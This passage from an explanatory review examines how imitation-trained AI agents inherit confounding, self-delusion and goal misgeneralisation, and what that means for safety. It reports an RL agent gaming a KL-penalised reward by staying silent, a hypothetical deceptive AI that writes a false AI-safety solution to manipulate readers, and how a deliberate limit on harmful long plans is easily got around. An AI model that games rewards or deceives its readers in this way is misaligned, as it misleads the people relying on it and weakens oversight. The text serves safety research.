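The table shows results for the model trained on the weakest players. That model's average gain was small because most of the improvement came from a few positions, where one blunder could decide the game. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because stronger players differ less from one another, and they measured less variety in those players' moves. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but this doesn't hold for players rated 1,500 and 2,000. They also say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

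Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of errors "skill denoising" and distinguish it from two other routes, skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested models on data from simulated experts with different knowledge and found that diversity in the data helps.

Both players in chess see the full position, so none of this shows that averaging can remove confounding. In the highway example, every driver always makes the right choice, so there are no individual errors to average out, and the agent still can't tell from the majority's choice whether the tail light is on. Lowering the temperature can even make an agent perform worse. In the risky-action example, if the uninformed agent trained on successes always took the more likely action, its success rate would fall from 53.75% to 50%.

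### What good performance under changed conditions would prove

We can partly test Pearl's claim about what a system can know by observing what the system does. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions across a wide range of changes to that environment. The result holds regardless of how the agent was trained.

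They prove this by reconstructing the causal model from the agent's decisions. An invented example shows the idea. An agent bets on whether a lawn is wet or dry. With probability p somebody turns on the sprinkler, and otherwise somebody dries the lawn. The agent knows p and always makes the better bet. As p rises, it switches from "dry" to "wet" at p = 0.625. At that point the two bets must be equally good, so

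0.625 × P(wet | do(sprinkler on)) = 0.5

and the probability that the sprinkler wets the lawn is 0.8. Nobody asked the agent about sprinklers, but its bets reveal what it knows about their effect. If the agent were slightly unreliable and switched somewhere between 0.60 and 0.65, the answer would lie between 0.77 and 0.83. Richens and Everitt similarly prove that when the agent's decisions are nearly optimal, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to how far they fall short.

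The theorem has demanding conditions. When told what has changed, the agent must cope with interventions on every variable that matters to its reward, including ones it can't observe. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect that environment. This last condition excludes most of the agents discussed here, because their actions affect what they meet next, as a car's steering does. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

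Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue goals with several stages. Suppose an agent can handle goals with up to n stages, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. One can then work out from its choices the probability P of any next state with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

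If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points for an agent that can handle 11 stages and 7.5 points for one that can handle 101. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result need not have learned anything about these probabilities. The theorem assumes the agent observes the whole state of the environment, so it doesn't cover hidden information.

We couldn't conclude that an imitator meeting these conditions knows only associations just because it learned by prediction. But the theorems don't show that imitation will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, as with the two hospitals whose pooled records looked the same. An imitator that did well under all these changes must therefore have used something besides such records, for example reports of experiments or assumptions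 that happened to be right.

A high score under familiar conditions is much weaker evidence that an agent has learned causal relationships than success under a wide range of changes. The robot model π0.5, for example, nearly always succeeded with its usual instructions but usually failed with new ones. Richens and Everitt still expect an agent that copes with a smaller set of changes to have learned some of the causal relationships, so robustness in one area is evidence of causal knowledge in that area.

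### Training on the agent's own attempts

The fifth premise is the weakest, because retraining an agent on its own attempts can remove self-delusion and, in the limit, predictor-policy incoherence. Douglas and colleagues argue that imitation is still a good way to start, because learning the rules of a game or the grammar of a language takes a lot of data, while correcting the false beliefs afterwards takes little.

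Their proofs that retraining works cover only a single hidden fact and tasks with a finite number of states. The researchers leave full-scale language models to future work.

Retraining removed most of the padlock model's false confidence, but the model opened the lock hardly more often because retraining does not supply the missing information. An agent can still get that information if it has a way to look for it. Once the ten fixed switches are right, a player who flips one switch at a time can try all 32 settings of the other five in 31 flips. A deluded model would have no reason to keep trying, so correcting its false confidence would matter a great deal in a longer game. Similarly, a medical agent that can order a test doesn't have to infer the result from what doctors usually prescribe.

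VPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, is an early example of an agent that needed both kinds of training. It learned to play the video game Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos didn't record which keys the players had pressed, so OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while it recorded their keys and mouse movements. A network trained on those recordings then inferred each missing action in the online videos from the frames before and after it. This worked because key presses have visible effects, but a player's plans are much harder to infer from video.

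The cloned agent could cut down trees and make a crafting table. OpenAI then trained it to imitate early-game play more closely, and finally used reinforcement learning. The final agent made a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long series of steps, in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Reinforcement learning from a randomly initialised network achieved almost nothing, so cloning supplied the basic skills and later training extended them. When OpenAI applied reinforcement learning directly to the first clone, the agent got stuck at smelting iron, probably because the clone almost never smelted it. Training on successes also struggles with actions that the starting policy hardly ever takes.

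Recent robots follow a similar pattern. Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6 on the robot's own attempts as well as on demonstrations, and reported in 2025 that this more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time on some of the hardest tasks. The chess models, by contrast, learned everything from cloning, and only the temperature was adjusted afterwards.

Many of today's most capable language agents are not pure imitators either, because their developers add reinforcement learning after pretraining. The distilled model that solved 34% of the 2025 AIME problems in a 2026 test had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned partly by reinforcement learning. Results like this count against a permanent limit on agents that begin with human data, but they can't show how capable the same agents would have become from predicting human behaviour alone.

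## Does confounded imitation make agents safer or only less predictable?

If further training can remove some of an imitator's mistakes, developers have to decide whether to remove them. An agent that misjudges its own actions may be unable to carry out a harmful plan, but it may also fail in ways its developers did not expect.

An agent is safer if it is less able or less inclined to cause serious harm. Developers can test its ability by giving it harmful tasks in a simulation, and its inclination by checking whether it attempts harm when it has the chance. An agent is less predictable if its behaviour in training and testing is a poorer guide to its behaviour in use.

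Confounded imitation can make the same agent both safer and less predictable. The simulated four-legged robots that relied on a misleading compass did about as well as the others under the training wind, but never reached the goal once the wind changed. A robot that fails this way can't carry out a harmful task, but no test under the original wind would have revealed the fault.

### Limits that could make an agent safer

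Many harmful plans work only if every step goes right. Predictor-policy incoherence makes an agent less likely to choose such plans, because the model predicts that the later steps will go as badly as they did for the average agent in the record. Suppose a plan needs six correct moves and the recorded agents got each one right half the time, so only 1 in 32 of those who started correctly finished it, while the other first move led to success half the time, whatever followed. An agent that imitates the successes then starts the six-move plan only once in 17 attempts, even though it would finish the plan every time it started.

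Douglas and colleagues suggest deliberately keeping such limits to help oversee capable models, though they do not test the idea. A developer would design the training data so that the model simulates powerful agents with mistaken beliefs about what they can control, or about which long sequences of actions they could complete.

One weakness of this idea is that useful projects also need many correct steps. The data would have to make the agent bad at long harmful plans but good at long useful ones, even where both require the same skills. The limit is also easy to get around, because it affects only whether the agent starts the plan. If a user supplies the first move, the agent makes the other five correctly.

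Routine training removes the limit too. If the agent in the example keeps training on its own successes, the odds that it starts the plan double with each further round. The odds are 1 to 16 after the first round, 1 to 1 after the fifth, and 16 to 1 after the ninth.

Missing information may offer more lasting protection, since an agent can't use a secret that nobody wrote down. But this protects only against harms that depend on the secret, so it doesn't help where the text already describes the whole method.

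### Imitation as a bound on behaviour

Another argument for safety doesn't depend on the agent making mistakes. If people never do something, an accurate imitator should hardly ever do it either. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a version of this for an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help:

1. The imitator keeps a list of rules that the demonstrator might be following, and updates the probability of each rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act.
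2. It ignores rules that have become very unlikely. A setting called α determines how unlikely a rule must be.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining rule gives.
4. It acts with these probabilities, which usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it lets the demonstrator choose.

In a simulated example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. At one point, the remaining rules gave one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%. The travel agent's true probability was 22%, and the imitator used the lowest of these, 11%. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

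As long as the demonstrator's true rule remains on the list, the imitator's total probability of taking an action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, where θ is the chance that the imitator asks for help at that step. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero. If all 531,441 rules in the restaurant example start out equally likely, the chance that the true rule ever drops off the list is at most about five in a billion.

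The theorem is much weaker for events that are rare but possible. With the restaurant example's settings, the bound is informative only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than one in a number with more than 10¹⁹ digits, so in practice the theorem guarantees little about anything the demonstrator might occasionally do.

The proof also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, an assumption Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many contexts. It further assumes that an action has the same effect whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it, a condition they call fairness.

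The fairness condition fails when the demonstrator acts on information the imitator can't see. Suppose 5% of patients are allergic to penicillin, and a doctor asks every patient about allergies but doesn't record the answers. The doctor gives penicillin only to the 95% who aren't allergic. An imitator that lacks the answers learns to give penicillin to a random 95% of patients, so 4.75% of its patients receive a drug they are allergic to.

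The imitator prescribes each drug exactly as often as the doctor does, but it causes reactions that the doctor never causes. Asking for help doesn't solve this, because the imitator asks only when the remaining rules give different probabilities, and it stops once they all give penicillin a 95% probability. So an agent can stay very close to human behaviour and still cause harm that no human in the record caused.

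### When training pushes against the imitator

Developers often train an imitator further to earn a reward, while penalising it for moving too far from the original imitator, usually as measured by KL divergence. They hope the agent will improve without doing anything a person would not do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions this hope.

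An agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitator, having seen limited data, gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that matches the imitator exactly will take the action 1% of the time, so its KL divergence from the imitator is zero but its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

The gap matters most in new situations. A careful imitator assigns some probability to people behaving differently after an event it has never seen, and it gives more weight to behaviour that is simple to describe. "After this event, do whatever earns the most reward" is a simple rule. If it takes 20 extra bits to write down, the imitator gives it a weight of roughly one in a million (2⁻²⁰). The agent can then switch to this rule for a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, however long it follows the rule afterwards.

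More training data hardly helps. Unprecedented events become more complicated to describe as the record grows, which raises the penalty, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Their theorem applies to an idealised predictor that no computer could run, so they also ran an experiment.

An agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher, and Mixtral itself played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for a conversation of 256 tokens. With the larger budget, the agent learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, which scored as neutral, and continuing the silence used almost none of the budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's conversations over this agent's 89% of the time. With the smaller budget, the agent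 was silent less consistently, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still preferred the original 85% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to make behaviour common that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from real teachers than from the imitator. The experiment supports their claim that an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty about simple behaviour. Their full argument also depends on the policies with the highest rewards being simple, which the experiment doesn't establish.

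One proposal is to measure the penalty against the cautious imitator from the 2021 paper. This imitator never overestimates the probability of an action as long as the demonstrator's true rule is among those it considers, so an agent that stays close to it also stays close to the demonstrator. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for large models, and the agent would sometimes have to ask for help. The penicillin problem would also remain, because the method compares the agent's actions with the demonstrator's and not the knowledge behind them.

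### How the same faults cause accidents

Most of these faults make an agent more likely to cause harm by accident. For example, developers may put the cloned driving policy that brakes in response to its own brake light on the road because it did well on held-out data, and its poor driving could then endanger pedestrians.

Self-delusion can defeat a safeguard that depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. Suppose a developer tells an agent to consult a person whenever its confidence is below 90%. Under this rule, the model that guessed "Maxwell" should have consulted someone, but once it has written the name, its confidence rises above 90% and it no longer does so.

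Asking an agent for a very good result can hide the danger of the actions that produce it. Suppose a chemical plant has records of 1,000 production runs, half of them at high speed. A fast run has a 1% chance of ending in an explosion and otherwise produces 120 units, while a normal-speed run always produces 100 units safely. Every run that produced 120 units was fast, and none of them exploded. An agent trained on these records and asked for 120 units therefore always chooses the fast setting, which raises the rate of explosions from 0.5% to 1%.

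The guarantee Russo proved doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the chosen definition of success, which here leaves out the harm from an explosion.

Further training on the agent's own attempts would make it better at carrying out long plans, but it would not correct the choice of speed if the developer kept selecting runs that produced 120 units. The agent could therefore become more capable while its choice of speed remained dangerous.

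### Asking for superhuman work

A prompt for extraordinary work can also change what kind of author a model imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with chess. In 1990, exceptional people had most likely played any exceptionally strong game, but by 2022 a computer had almost certainly played any sufficiently strong one.

The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose AI systems wrote 1% of 100 million documents and people wrote the rest. One in a thousand of the AI documents solves some very hard problem, compared with one in a million of the human ones. AI systems then wrote about 1,000 solutions and people wrote about 99, so a model asked for a solution has a 91% chance of imitating an AI author. If the two groups were equally likely to solve the problem, the chance would be 1%.

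Imitation can be dangerous if the imagined author has harmful aims. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of asking a model for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated one year ahead. Human researchers are unlikely to finish so soon, so the model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having written a false solution to manipulate its readers, and then produce what such an AI would write. The training data doesn't have to include text by a malicious AI, since the model only needs to represent the possibility that such a system could exist. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either, because even a poor imitation of a manipulative author could mislead people.

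As with luck, the model selects by outcome and then reproduces whatever usually accompanies that outcome. Here it reproduces an author's aims, which we don't want it to copy.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies and find problems with each:

- A prompt could describe a world in which AI progress had stopped. But suppose the model gives a 1% chance that a superintelligent AI already exists and would fake exactly the evidence in the prompt. If that evidence has only a 0.01% chance of arising honestly, the model will conclude with 99% confidence that the AI faked it.
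- Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but they may miss some, and an AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.
- Users could accept only answers that a program can prove correct, but few useful answers take that form.
- They could divide the work into many small, plausible requests. If each has an independent one in a thousand chance of producing a deceptive author, they should expect one such answer in every thousand.

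Their simplest advice is to use less ambitious prompts. A developer can try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt doesn't improve the answers but makes the model more likely to imitate an AI author.

One objection is that the warning assumes that a model predicts text by working out what the world must be like. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a language model might instead be a loose collection of rules of thumb, and they are unsure how well their account fits models trained further on human feedback. When they told GPT-3.5 to write as if from the future, it tended to write like a person today. This tendency makes the model less likely to imitate a future AI, but it also makes superhuman work harder to get from it.

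The researchers' own example of an AI author is weak evidence. A version of GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it. Its developers had trained that version to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. When the researchers asked about the author at the start of the text, the model gave the name Sophia.

The tests of expert personas described earlier also count somewhat against the warning. Asking for an expert often made little difference to accuracy in recent models, so these models may not rely heavily on the author a prompt describes. However, the tests used questions that people can answer, and the warning is about work that people can't do. The calculation also supports only the step from superhuman work to an AI author. Whether the model predicts an author with harmful aims depends on what kinds of AI system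 it treats as likely. Hubinger and colleagues see this dependence as the central difficulty, because it makes the method safe only if AI systems were likely to be safe anyway.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also learn a misleading correlation without copying anybody. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by trial and error to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and only the coin earned a reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

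"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent in a changed environment earns little of the intended reward because it competently pursues something else. The failure counts as misgeneralisation rather than incompetence if the agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a policy with no goal. Because the goal is inferred from behaviour, more than one may fit. Agents trained on the game CoinRun might have been heading for the wall beside the coin, although further tests favoured "move right".

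In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

Goal misgeneralisation and causal confusion have the same basic cause. Two things go together throughout training, the learner relies on the wrong one, and tests under the same conditions can't reveal the mistake. Training data in which the two things occur separately can reduce both problems. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned the right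 goal by continuing to train, without rewards, in levels where the coin had been moved.

The CoinRun agents, however, learned from the results of their own actions, not from a demonstrator whose reasons could be hidden. Learning this way protects an agent from mistaking a demonstrator's knowledge for its own, but not from goal misgeneralisation. Causal confusion concerns what triggers an action, while goal misgeneralisation concerns what the actions achieve. A car that stays stopped at a green light shows causal confusion and little skill. The robot arms that carried out their old task when given a new instruction are closer to goal misgeneralisation, because they competently did something nobody had asked for.

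Langosco and colleagues argue that competence can make the failure more dangerous, because a capable agent can overcome obstacles on the way to a very bad result, while an incompetent one risks only accidents. That distinction is reasonable for an agent with broad abilities, but for one that controls a car or a chemical plant, an accident may be the worst possible outcome.

### Four questions about each failure

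Whether a failure makes an agent safer depends on whether it reduces harmful ability, raises the risk of accidents, shows up in tests, and survives further training. The answers below are judgements based on the mechanisms and experiments described so far.

| Failure | Less able to do harm? | More accidents? | Can tests detect it? | Does it survive further training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cue | Only where the cue misleads it | Yes | Only if they separate the cue from the cause | Yes, unless training separates them |
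| Hidden information | Yes, if the harm requires that information | Yes | Yes, in trials without the information | Yes, unless the agent can obtain the information |
| Own action taken as evidence | Somewhat, because it misses its own failures | Yes | Yes, by hiding its earlier actions from it | Mostly not, if it trains on real results |
| Luck taken for skill | Little | Yes, especially with ambitious targets | Yes, but rare disasters need many trials | Yes, if selection by lucky results continues |
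| Later actions assumed to be average | Yes, for long plans | Little | Yes, by supplying the first moves | No, it fades with retraining |
| Goal misgeneralisation | No | Yes, and a capable agent can do more damage | Only if they separate the two goals | Yes, unless training separates them |

The failure that best limits harmful plans is the agent's assumption that its later actions will be average, but ordinary training removes it. Reliance on a wrong cue gives little protection and is harder to remove. Gerigk and colleagues' remedy for π0.5 failed in one of three training runs, and a developer who tested only a successful run would have had no warning that it could fail.

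Self-delusion is easier to test for because a developer doesn't need to know which facts the model lacks. The developer can repeat Kumaran and colleagues' comparison, first with the model's initial answer visible to it and then with that answer hidden.

When the bad outcome is rare, it is difficult to tell from tests whether an agent is safe or just lucky. The agent in the chemical plant has a 37% chance of completing 100 test runs without an explosion. About 300 runs would reduce that chance to 5%, but only if the tests reproduce the conditions that cause explosions.
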